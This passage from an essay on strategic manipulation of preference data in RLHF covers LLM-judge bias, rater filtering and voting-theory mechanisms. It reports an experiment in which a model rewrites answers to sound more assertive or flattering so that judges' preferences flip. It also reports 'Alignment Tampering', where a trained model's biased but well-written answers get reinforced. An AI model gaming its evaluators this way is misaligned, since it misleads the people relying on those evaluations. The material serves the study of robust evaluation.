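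*HelpSteer2-Preference* reports more reassuring results. Its annotators saw two answers together, scored each on a five-point scale and then stated a preference from −3 to 3. The difference between the scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference. The correlation may be high partly because annotators had just written down the scores. Even so, they preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

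The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on 2,985 prompts, each with a known better answer. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 91.5. Giving more weight to strong preferences raised the comparison model's score to 92.7, and training on the ratings first and then on the weighted comparisons raised it to 93.7. With careful annotators, the two formats were about equally useful. The strength labels added just over a point, but they are the part of a comparison that a strategic rater can exaggerate.

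### Manipulation by whoever writes the answer

A judge without any stake in the result can still be misled by the answers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four language models as judges, using answers to 80 questions from a public test called MT-Bench:

1. The judge compares two answers and also scores each one separately from 1 to 7.
2. Another model rewrites the answer that the judge liked less. It makes the answer more assertive, more complex in its wording or more flattering, under instructions not to change any facts or correct any errors.
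3. The judge evaluates the pair again.

The judges' preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when they compared answers and 9% when they scored them. The results were similar for all four judges and all three styles.

A rater making a single comparison can't exaggerate how much better one answer is. But even a slight honest preference counts as a full win, so a writer may gain a whole vote by making an answer sound a little more confident. Scoring gives raters more room to exaggerate, but it gave the writer less influence in this experiment.

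In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that followed the same formatting instructions equally well, then changed the style of one, leaving the judges only style to decide on. The judges' scores tied in 85–93% of pairs, but their comparisons tied in only 2–7%, although a tie was allowed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports similar behaviour from two OpenAI models, which gave pairs of answers nearly equal scores on average but still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again.

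Scores may resist manipulation partly because judges give almost every answer a similar score, which also makes the scores less useful. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that model judges often give good answers more than 8 out of 10 and that some give bad answers an average of 7 to 8. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Tripathi and colleagues made instruction-breaking answers sound more assertive, scores still separated them from correct answers about as well as before. Comparisons did much worse, especially when the answer broke only one or two of its three instructions.

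The researchers also rewrote the answers of a leaderboard's three lowest-ranked models in an assertive style. The models then rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but moved less in one based on scores.

Comparisons are the better choice for some purposes. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that adding test questions could improve the reliability of scores given under a generic rubric only up to a limit, while comparisons had no such limit. The comparisons were biased toward the answer shown first, which gained an average of 8.6 percentage points. Developers can balance out this bias by showing each pair in both orders, but this doesn't balance out the effect of an assertive tone, which stays with the answer in either position.

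In RLHF, the model being trained usually writes the answers that raters judge. *Alignment Tampering*, a 2026 conference paper, explains how this can reinforce a model's biases: if its biased answers are also better written, raters will honestly prefer them, and the reward model will learn to favour the bias along with the quality. In the paper's experiments, training amplified sexist messages and the promotion of particular brands. Existing methods for making RLHF more robust didn't fully solve the problem without making the answers worse. Replacing comparisons with a single overall score probably wouldn't help, because a score doesn't record the rater's reasons either.

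### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Some ratings don't reflect a settled opinion. In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a short greeting, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same dangerous request about a nuclear reactor. Across three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

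One remedy is to drop the least consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on a dataset of harm ratings. They measured consistency by comparing how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme, such as financial harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They then kept the more consistent half of the annotators and took majority votes among panels of five. According to the paper, filtering changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix gives counts instead, with the verdict changing on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

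The less consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so dropping them makes the labels stricter. The researchers didn't test the effect on a reward model, so it is unknown whether the stricter labels are better. The annotators' age, politics and other recorded traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent.

This filter could help a strategic rater. Someone who wants a system to refuse requests on a theme might give every prompt on that theme a score of 100. Because these scores don't vary, the rater looks perfectly consistent. Suppose 10 of 100 raters do this. If the filter removes the less consistent half of the raters and keeps all ten, their share of the votes rises from 10% to 20%.

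### Which lies leave a trace

In the five-rater example, M could make A win by giving it a 7 and B a 1. If she did this on every prompt, her scores would cluster at the two ends of the scale. That pattern wouldn't prove she was lying, because the workers in the 2023 experiment also gave many answers the top score of 7.

M can avoid even this clue by rearranging her honest scores, which were 6, 5, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D. If she reports 6, 1, 5 and 2 instead, A wins by 24 points to 23. Asking her to compare the answers as well wouldn't expose her, because her false scores imply the order A, C, D, B, the same false ranking that makes A win under the Borda count and in pooled comparisons.

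Cycles are another possible clue in comparisons. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure from the statisticians Kendall and Smith:

consistency = 1 − (number of cycles of three items / largest possible number)

Four answers can form at most two such cycles. If M lies only about B and D, she claims that B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, and her consistency falls to 0.5. If she also says that C beats B, the cycle disappears and her consistency returns to 1, so the score doesn't reveal the more effective lie. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

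Honest judges also produce cycles. A rater who sees no difference among three answers and picks at random from each pair will create a cycle a quarter of the time. Tripathi and colleagues found inconsistent orderings in 7.6% of cases with a large Llama 3 model and 10.8% with a smaller one. A cycle is therefore better evidence of indifference or carelessness than of strategy.

Where a contradiction occurs is more informative. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) links model judges' inconsistencies to pairs that are close in quality, as the 2023 experiment did for people. A single false answer about two similar items therefore looks like an ordinary mistake. M's claim that D beats B stands out more, because the other four raters all prefer B. She might have unusual taste, but that becomes less likely if she votes against strong rivals of the same model on many prompts.

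*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that developers can't check such votes against an answer key. Raters who make the same odd choice may not be colluding, since *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* warns that shared working conditions can push honest raters' judgements in the same direction. Repeating questions catches people who answer at random, but a strategic rater who always favours the same model would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between.

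A better test uses what the rater stands to gain. In *Catch Me if I Can*, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) studied students and reviewers who rank one another's work, where everyone's interest is known. Their test calculates how much each person's ranking helps her own work. It then reassigns authorship at random many times and calculates how much the same rankings would help by chance.

The researchers told 55 students to manipulate their rankings in a game with 20 players, in which each player ranked four others under the Borda count. In the first round, half of those with an identifiable strategy reversed the honest order, which gains nothing on average. By the fourth round, nearly all of them were putting their closest rivals last.

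In the first four rounds, the test detected the manipulation in 57–100% of trials when it had honest rankings for comparison. Without them, it detected the manipulation in at most 17% of trials, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%. In a fifth round, where the students knew they were playing against other manipulators, it detected the manipulation in less than 10% of trials with or without honest rankings. The researchers attribute this to an unlucky assignment of players.

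The test also assumes that a rater's honest opinions are unrelated to her interests, which would be doubtful for a skating judge who sincerely prefers her own country's style. The test couldn't be used on a public leaderboard, because nobody knows which model an anonymous visitor wants to win.

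## Rules and limits on answers that make lying unprofitable

A developer who can't catch dishonest raters can try to remove any gain from lying. One way is to restrict the answers raters may give, with a shorter scale or a fixed number of high scores. Another is to combine the answers differently, with a median or a lottery.

### Coarser scales

M gave A a 7 and B a 1, so a shorter scale might seem to restrain her. In a large group it takes away nothing that a strategic rater would use. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, study rules that add up points. Each voter tries to break a tie for first place in favour of the candidate she prefers, so her expected gain from a ballot is

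gain = sum over all pairs i and j of (points for i − points for j) × (chance that i and j tie) × (value of i − value of j)

In a large electorate, one ballot hardly affects the chance of a tie, so each extra point a voter gives a candidate helps or hurts the voter by about the same amount. The voter's best score is therefore always the highest or lowest allowed.

Suppose M is one of thousands of raters and D has no chance of winning. She values A, B and C at 6, 5 and 2. If she raises B's score, she loses 1 if that lifts B over A and gains 3 if it lifts B over C. She should give B a 1 if a tie between A and B is more than three times as likely as a tie between B and C, and a 7 if it is less than three times as likely. A 4 is as good as a 1 or a 7 only if it is exactly three times as likely. Even then, B's total would be the same if half the raters who give B a 4 gave it a 7 and the other half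 gave it a 1.

Núñez and Laslier call a ballot extremal if it treats some candidates differently and isn't a mixture of other ballots. They prove that two point-adding rules have the same equilibria in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same after rescaling. In an equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing only their own vote. On a seven-point scale, the extremal ballots contain only 1s and 7s, which match the two choices in approval voting, so strategic voters would elect the same candidates under both rules.

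Rankings don't reduce to approval voting in this way, because no list of Borda points is a weighted average of other such lists. Every ranking is therefore extremal. Núñez and Laslier also prove that two rules that award fixed points for each rank are equivalent only if their points match after rescaling.

A coarser scale can protect honest raters from strategic ones. If raters can only approve or disapprove, everyone who approves one answer and disapproves of another puts the same gap between them, so an honest rater's gap counts as much as a strategic rater's. But raters can't report a slight preference, and Núñez and Laslier cite field studies in which voters said they liked having finer scales.

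The equivalence fails in small groups, because one ballot can decide which candidates tie. In an example from the same paper, seven voters score X, Y and Z from 0 to 2. One voter values Y at 6, Z at 1 and X at 0. She gives Y a 2 and X a 0, and must decide what to give Z. The other votes leave X on 6 points and Z on 5. Another voter chooses his score for Y at random, so Y finishes on 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability. If ties are broken at random, her options are as follows.

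| Her score for Z | Result | Her expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X wins, or ties with Y a third of the time | 1.00 |
| 1 | X and Z tie, and Y joins them a third of the time | 1.11 |
| 2 | Z wins | 1.00 |

The middle score is best because it brings Z level with X, her last choice, without ending Y's chances. *Overstating*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, adds that even in small electorates, a finer scale does not significantly change which candidates can win.

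### When the average itself is the outcome

Raters sometimes care about an item's final score rather than which item wins. Suppose five raters think an answer deserves 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and each wants the average to be as close as possible to her own score. Honest scores average 2.8. The two who want a 5 will vote 10 to push the average up, and the other three will vote 0 to push it down. The average settles at 4, where no rater can move it closer to the score she wants.

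*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that in every equilibrium of average voting, everyone who wants a higher result votes the maximum and everyone who wants a lower one votes the minimum. Only a rater who gets exactly the result she wants may vote in between. In these equilibria, no group can do better by changing its votes together.

They see the same behaviour in a French tax that firms must pay but may divide among schools and training programmes. The final division is a weighted average of the firms' choices, and firms typically give their whole share to one institution. But Renault and Trannoy also cite an experiment in which participants exaggerated only moderately, and the result fell between the honest average and the strategic one.

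For a large group and a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that if the honest average is μ, the strategic average lies between 1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ. An honest average of 0.5 can therefore move to anywhere from 0.29 to 0.71. The largest possible shift is 0.25. It happens, for example, when half the raters want 0 and half want 0.5. The second half all vote 1, and the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5. (The paper's introduction gives 0.21 as the maximum, but that is the shift at an honest average of 0.5.)

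### Budgets for strong opinions

A rater who can call every preference strong loses nothing by exaggerating. A budget forces her to choose which preferences to exaggerate, but giving her a fixed number of points to divide among the candidates in one election isn't enough to prevent exaggeration. Núñez and Laslier show that strategic voters in a large election would put all their points on one candidate, as if each had a single vote.

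Spreading the budget over many decisions works better. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example in which two people must choose between options a and b. Each person prefers either a or b, by either 1 or 2 points, and all four combinations are equally likely. They would like the stronger preference to win, with a coin flip if the two are equally strong. If they face only one decision, each will always claim a strong preference.

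Jackson and Sonnenschein instead link many such decisions and require each person to report each of the four possible preferences exactly a quarter of the time. The rule then treats the reports as true. A person gets her way 87.5% of the time when she reports a strong preference and 62.5% of the time when she reports a weak one. Suppose getting her way is worth 2 points to her in one decision and 1 point in another. Honest reports give her an expected 2.375 points from the two decisions, and swapping the reports gives her 2.125. With honest reports, each person averages 1.19 points per decision, compared with 1.125 under a simple vote with coin flips for ties.

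The general proof starts with any rule that is efficient on average, meaning no other rule would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. If a person shuffles her reports among the decisions, the others still face the same mix of reports from her, so their average payoffs don't change. If shuffling made her better off, building the same shuffle into the rule would benefit her without hurting anyone else, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

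Some lies remain because a person may have strong preferences on more decisions than her quota allows. The share of decisions affected shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so a hundred times as many decisions would cut the share to about a tenth. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects that paper's bound on the number of lies, and the main theorem still holds with the looser bound.

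With three or more people, a group might coordinate its reports against someone else. The full mechanism therefore checks whether a group's reports depend on another person's reports more than they would if everyone's opinions were independent, and replaces reports that fail this check with random ones. A person who is as honest as her quota allows can then get close to her target payoff, whatever the others do.

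These results require the organiser to know how often each person holds each opinion, and opinions to be independent between people and between decisions. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) studies a principal who leaves several decisions to a better-informed agent. If the principal doesn't know how the circumstances of the different decisions are jointly distributed, linking them brings no gain in the worst case. The paper also reports that Ball and Kattwinkel (2026) bounded the errors from small samples and wrong quotas and showed that no other way of linking could improve their guarantee.

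In AI training, a budget could be a quota of 7s, 6s and so on for every hundred answers a rater scores. This discourages lying by a rater who cares about each answer separately, but not by one who wants the same model to win on every prompt. She could give her 7s to that model and her 1s to its closest rival and still meet the quota exactly. The quota would also force an honest rater who happened to receive mostly poor answers to overrate some of them.

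*A simple scheme to improve the efficiency of referenda* (Casella and Gelman, 2008) proposes a budget that needs much less information. Each voter gets one vote on each of several yes-or-no proposals, plus one bonus vote to add to any of them. Voting against her real preference never helps a voter, so she only has to decide where to use the bonus vote. In the paper's basic model, the unique equilibrium is for each voter to use it on the proposal she cares about most.

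With 1,000 voters, five proposals and a bonus worth one ordinary vote, their formulas give a voter a 52.0% chance of getting the result she wants on the proposal she cares about most and 51.0% on each of the others. Without the bonus, she would have a 51.3% chance on each. If voters' preference strengths are spread evenly from zero to the maximum, the bonus raises their expected advantage over coin flips by about 5%. A bonus worth three ordinary votes would not help, and a larger one would leave voters worse off, because other people's bonus votes would make the results on a voter's other proposals too unpredictable.

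Casella and Gelman expect a bonus vote to help most when voters are evenly divided but one side feels more strongly. If strong preferences are consistently more common on that side, the bonus vote improves expected welfare whatever its weight.

A ranking is also a budget, because a rater who ranks four answers must give out 3, 2, 1 and 0 Borda points, using each number once. *Prior-Free Delegation* likewise groups rankings with budgets and quotas as ways of linking decisions. M had to give C and D the points she took from B, but this didn't deter her, because C and D were too far behind to win and only the winner mattered. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's scheme, every report affects a decision that the person cares about, so a misplaced report always does her some harm.

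### Medians in one dimension

Taking the median can remove the incentive to exaggerate without imposing a budget on raters. The outcome must be a position on a single line, such as one answer's score. Each rater must also have single-peaked preferences, meaning she has an ideal position and likes the outcome less the further it moves from there in either direction.

Under these conditions the median is strategyproof. A rater whose ideal is below the median can change the median only by reporting a number above it, which moves the result further from her ideal. The reverse is true for a rater whose ideal is above the median. In the earlier example, the raters wanted 1, 1, 2, 5 and 5, so the median is 2, and no rater can move it closer to her ideal by lying.

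Hervé Moulin found all the rules of this kind in 1980. Renault and Trannoy state his theorem for efficient rules that use only the n raters' ideals and treat all raters alike. Such a rule is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the n ideals together with n − 1 fixed numbers. When n is odd, putting half of the fixed numbers at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the ideals.

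If the fixed numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the five raters' result is 4, the same as when they all exaggerated under averaging, rather than the honest average of 2.8. Renault and Trannoy prove that evenly spaced fixed numbers always reproduce the equilibrium of average voting when raters have equal weight. A developer who uses this strategyproof rule can therefore ask for honest scores, but will still get the result that strategic averaging would have produced.

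The median can be manipulated if preferences have more than one peak. Suppose a rater wants a safety filter set at 2 out of 10 but thinks half measures are useless, so she prefers 9 to 5. If the other two raters want 5 and 9, her honest report gives a median of 5, but she can raise it to 9 by reporting 9. Taking a separate median for each of several features also requires that the features can vary independently, as the pessimistic median assumes.

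Pairwise comparisons can also be strategyproof when voters' preferences are restricted. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, considers an odd number of voters whose preferences always produce a Condorcet winner, as single-peaked preferences do. Choosing that winner is strategyproof because anyone who prefers another option already votes for it against the winner. This guarantee doesn't cover preferences that produce no Condorcet winner. For sufficiently broad sets of preferences that include such cases, Brandt proves that the only strategyproof rules under which every option can win are random dictatorships, which pick a voter at random and follow her first choice.

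### Median grades for several items

Balinski and Laraki recommend choosing among several items by their median grades. They argue that the median is the hardest grade to manipulate in the worst case. If five raters give different grades, any one of them can raise the highest grade, but only three can raise the median and only three can lower it.

The main objection is that many raters care more about which item wins than what grade it gets. M couldn't move either median, but in Durand's simulations large groups often could. Medians can also give most raters a reason to lie, as in this example with five raters.

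| Item | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Rater 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Four of the five raters prefer X, but Y wins on the median grade. If rater 4 lowers Y's grade from 6 to 1, Y's median falls to 2 and X wins. X would have won without anyone lying if the raters had simply voted between the two, or if the mean had been used (4.6 to 4.0).

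### A lottery that rewards honesty

Suppose a developer draws one rater and one pair of answers at random, and outputs whichever of the two that rater prefers. The five-rater example has six pairs of answers, so there are 30 equally likely draws. An answer's Borda count is the number of these draws it wins, so B, with 12 points, has a 12/30 chance of being the output.

M always does best by reporting honestly. Her lie changes the result only if the draw picks her and a pair she lied about, and then she gets the answer she likes less. If she ranks C and D above B, B's chance falls from 12/30 to 10/30, C and D gain 1/30 each, and A stays at 11/30. She scores C 3 points below B and D 4 points below B, so the lie lowers her expected score by 7/30 of a point.

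The same false ranking made A win under the Borda count. In the lottery, every point affects the chances of winning, so her budget of ranks discourages lying, as Jackson and Sonnenschein intended. The developer needs only one comparison from the chosen rater, not a full ranking.

Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) call this the randomised Borda rule in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* and note that several researchers rediscovered it independently. The random dictatorship is also strategyproof, as is a lottery that draws a pair of answers at random and holds a majority vote between them. The table gives each answer's chance of winning, out of 30, and the expected value of the five raters' mean honest score for the winner.

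| Lottery | A | B | C | D | Expected mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rater's favourite | 12 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 5.16 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 4.77 |
| Random rater's choice from a random pair | 11 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 4.53 |

Always choosing B would give a mean of 5.4. If M lies successfully under an ordinary rule, A wins with a mean of 4.8. Both lotteries that use pairs have slightly lower means than that.

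A majority vote on a random pair of answers is less likely to select the raters' favorite when there are more answers. Even if every rater ranks the same answer first, it wins only if it is drawn, which happens with probability 2/m for m answers, or 2% for 100 answers. Brandt and colleagues prove that no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a Condorcet winner a better chance than 2/m when there are at least three voters and three options. Among strategyproof lotteries that treat all voters alike and all options alike, only the majority vote on a random pair guarantees a 2/m chance.

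A random dictatorship always picks a unanimous favourite, but it can miss a widely liked compromise. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives the example of 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite but share the same second choice. That second choice cannot win, although almost every voter would prefer it to the result.

### Gibbard's theorem and Barberà's characterisation

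These drawbacks are hard to avoid. A 1977 theorem by Gibbard, which Kleine Buening and colleagues used, shows that every strategyproof lottery based on strict rankings is a probability mixture of rules that count only one voter's ballot and rules under which only two fixed options can win. Gibbard called the random dictatorship and the majority vote on a random pair "unattractive".

One step in the theorem's proof shows that when a voter swaps two neighbouring options, X and Y, in her ranking, a strategyproof lottery can only move probability between X and Y. The total probability of the options above them can't change. If the swap raised it, a voter who cared mainly about those options would gain by making the swap falsely. If the swap lowered it, a voter whose true ranking was the swapped one would gain by reversing it. Similar reasoning applies to the other options.

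Gibbard also showed that, with three or more options, a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of dictatorships if it never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other option. If there is never another lottery that all voters would prefer, a strategyproof lottery must have one fixed voter as dictator. The main theorem assumes that voters can't rank options equally. Gibbard noted that allowing ties adds some strategyproof rules, such as letting a deputy choose among the dictator's tied favourites. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, 2015) cites later work showing that with ties the only reasonable strategyproof lotteries are still a form of random dictatorship.

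Salvador Barberà described the strategyproof lotteries that treat all voters alike and all options alike. As Brandt and colleagues restate his result, each is a mixture of two types:

- In a point voting scheme, each rank gives an option a fixed amount of chance, and higher ranks never give less than lower ones. A random dictatorship gives it all to the first place.
- In a supporting size scheme, an option's chance depends on how many voters prefer it to each of the others. The majority vote on a random pair is an example.

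The randomised Borda rule belongs to both types. In the five-rater example, each rater's first, second, third and fourth places add 3/30, 2/30, 1/30 and 0 to an option's chance of being picked. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) gives another point voting scheme, the harmonic rule. Half the time, it picks among all the options with equal chances. Otherwise, a second place adds half as much to an option's chance as a first place, a third place adds a third as much as a first, and so on.

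A developer who wants good answers more often might make each answer's chance rise faster than its Borda score, but the lottery would then fall outside Barberà's family. If each chance were proportional to the fourth power of the Borda score, B's chance under honest reports would rise from 40% to 58%. M's false ranking would then raise her average from 5.35 to 5.40, so she would again benefit from lying. Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, had already proved that rules that respect unanimity and leave little to chance are either manipulable or dictatorial.

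In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) studies what becomes possible if only some voters must have no incentive to lie. One of his rules elects any option that a majority ranks first, and otherwise picks at random, with equal probability, among all the options that at least one voter ranks first. This rule is strategyproof for voters with a strong favourite, meaning that the gap in utility between their first and second choices is at least as large as the sum of the gaps between their second choice and each lower one. Among the five raters, only R2 meets this condition.

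Lederer also proves a limit for voters who are nearly indifferent between their top two choices. If a strategyproof lottery never picks an option that everyone ranks below the same alternative, the probability it can guarantee an option is hardly more than the share of voters who rank that option first. The impossibility proof of Kleine Buening and colleagues also uses raters whose top two rewards are nearly equal, so Lederer's result covers part of the gap in that proof. Suppose k raters each have a different favourite, share a second choice they like almost as much, and get almost nothing from any other answer. Such a lottery would rarely choose the shared answer, so the average reward would be about k times lower than the best possible.

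### Numeric scores and Hylland's theorem

Numeric scores show how strongly a rater feels, which rankings leave out, but they don't let a strategyproof lottery do better if it must pick an option whenever every rater likes it best. Aanund Hylland proved in an unpublished 1980 paper that, with at least three options, every such lottery is a random dictatorship, even if raters report exact numeric values. The lottery can use a rater's numbers only to identify their favourite.

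Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof, which begins with two raters. Suppose rater 1 likes A best, while rater 2 likes B best and A almost as much. Rater 2 could get A for certain by claiming it as her favourite. Honest scores must give her nearly as good a result, so the lottery has to put almost all the chance on A and B. Rater 1's scores for the other options can't affect how that chance is split between A and B, or she would report whichever scores gave A the larger share. The rest of the proof shows that the same split applies to every pair of favourites, then extends the result to more raters by treating two of them as one.

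The randomised Borda rule escapes the theorem only because it doesn't always pick a unanimous favourite. Dutta and colleagues found another exception, for raters who actually value any two options either equally or at least a fixed amount apart. Other strategyproof lotteries then exist, but they approach random dictatorships as that amount shrinks. A seven-point scale doesn't create this exception for raters with finer opinions, because the exception depends on the smallest difference they care about, not on how many scores they can report.
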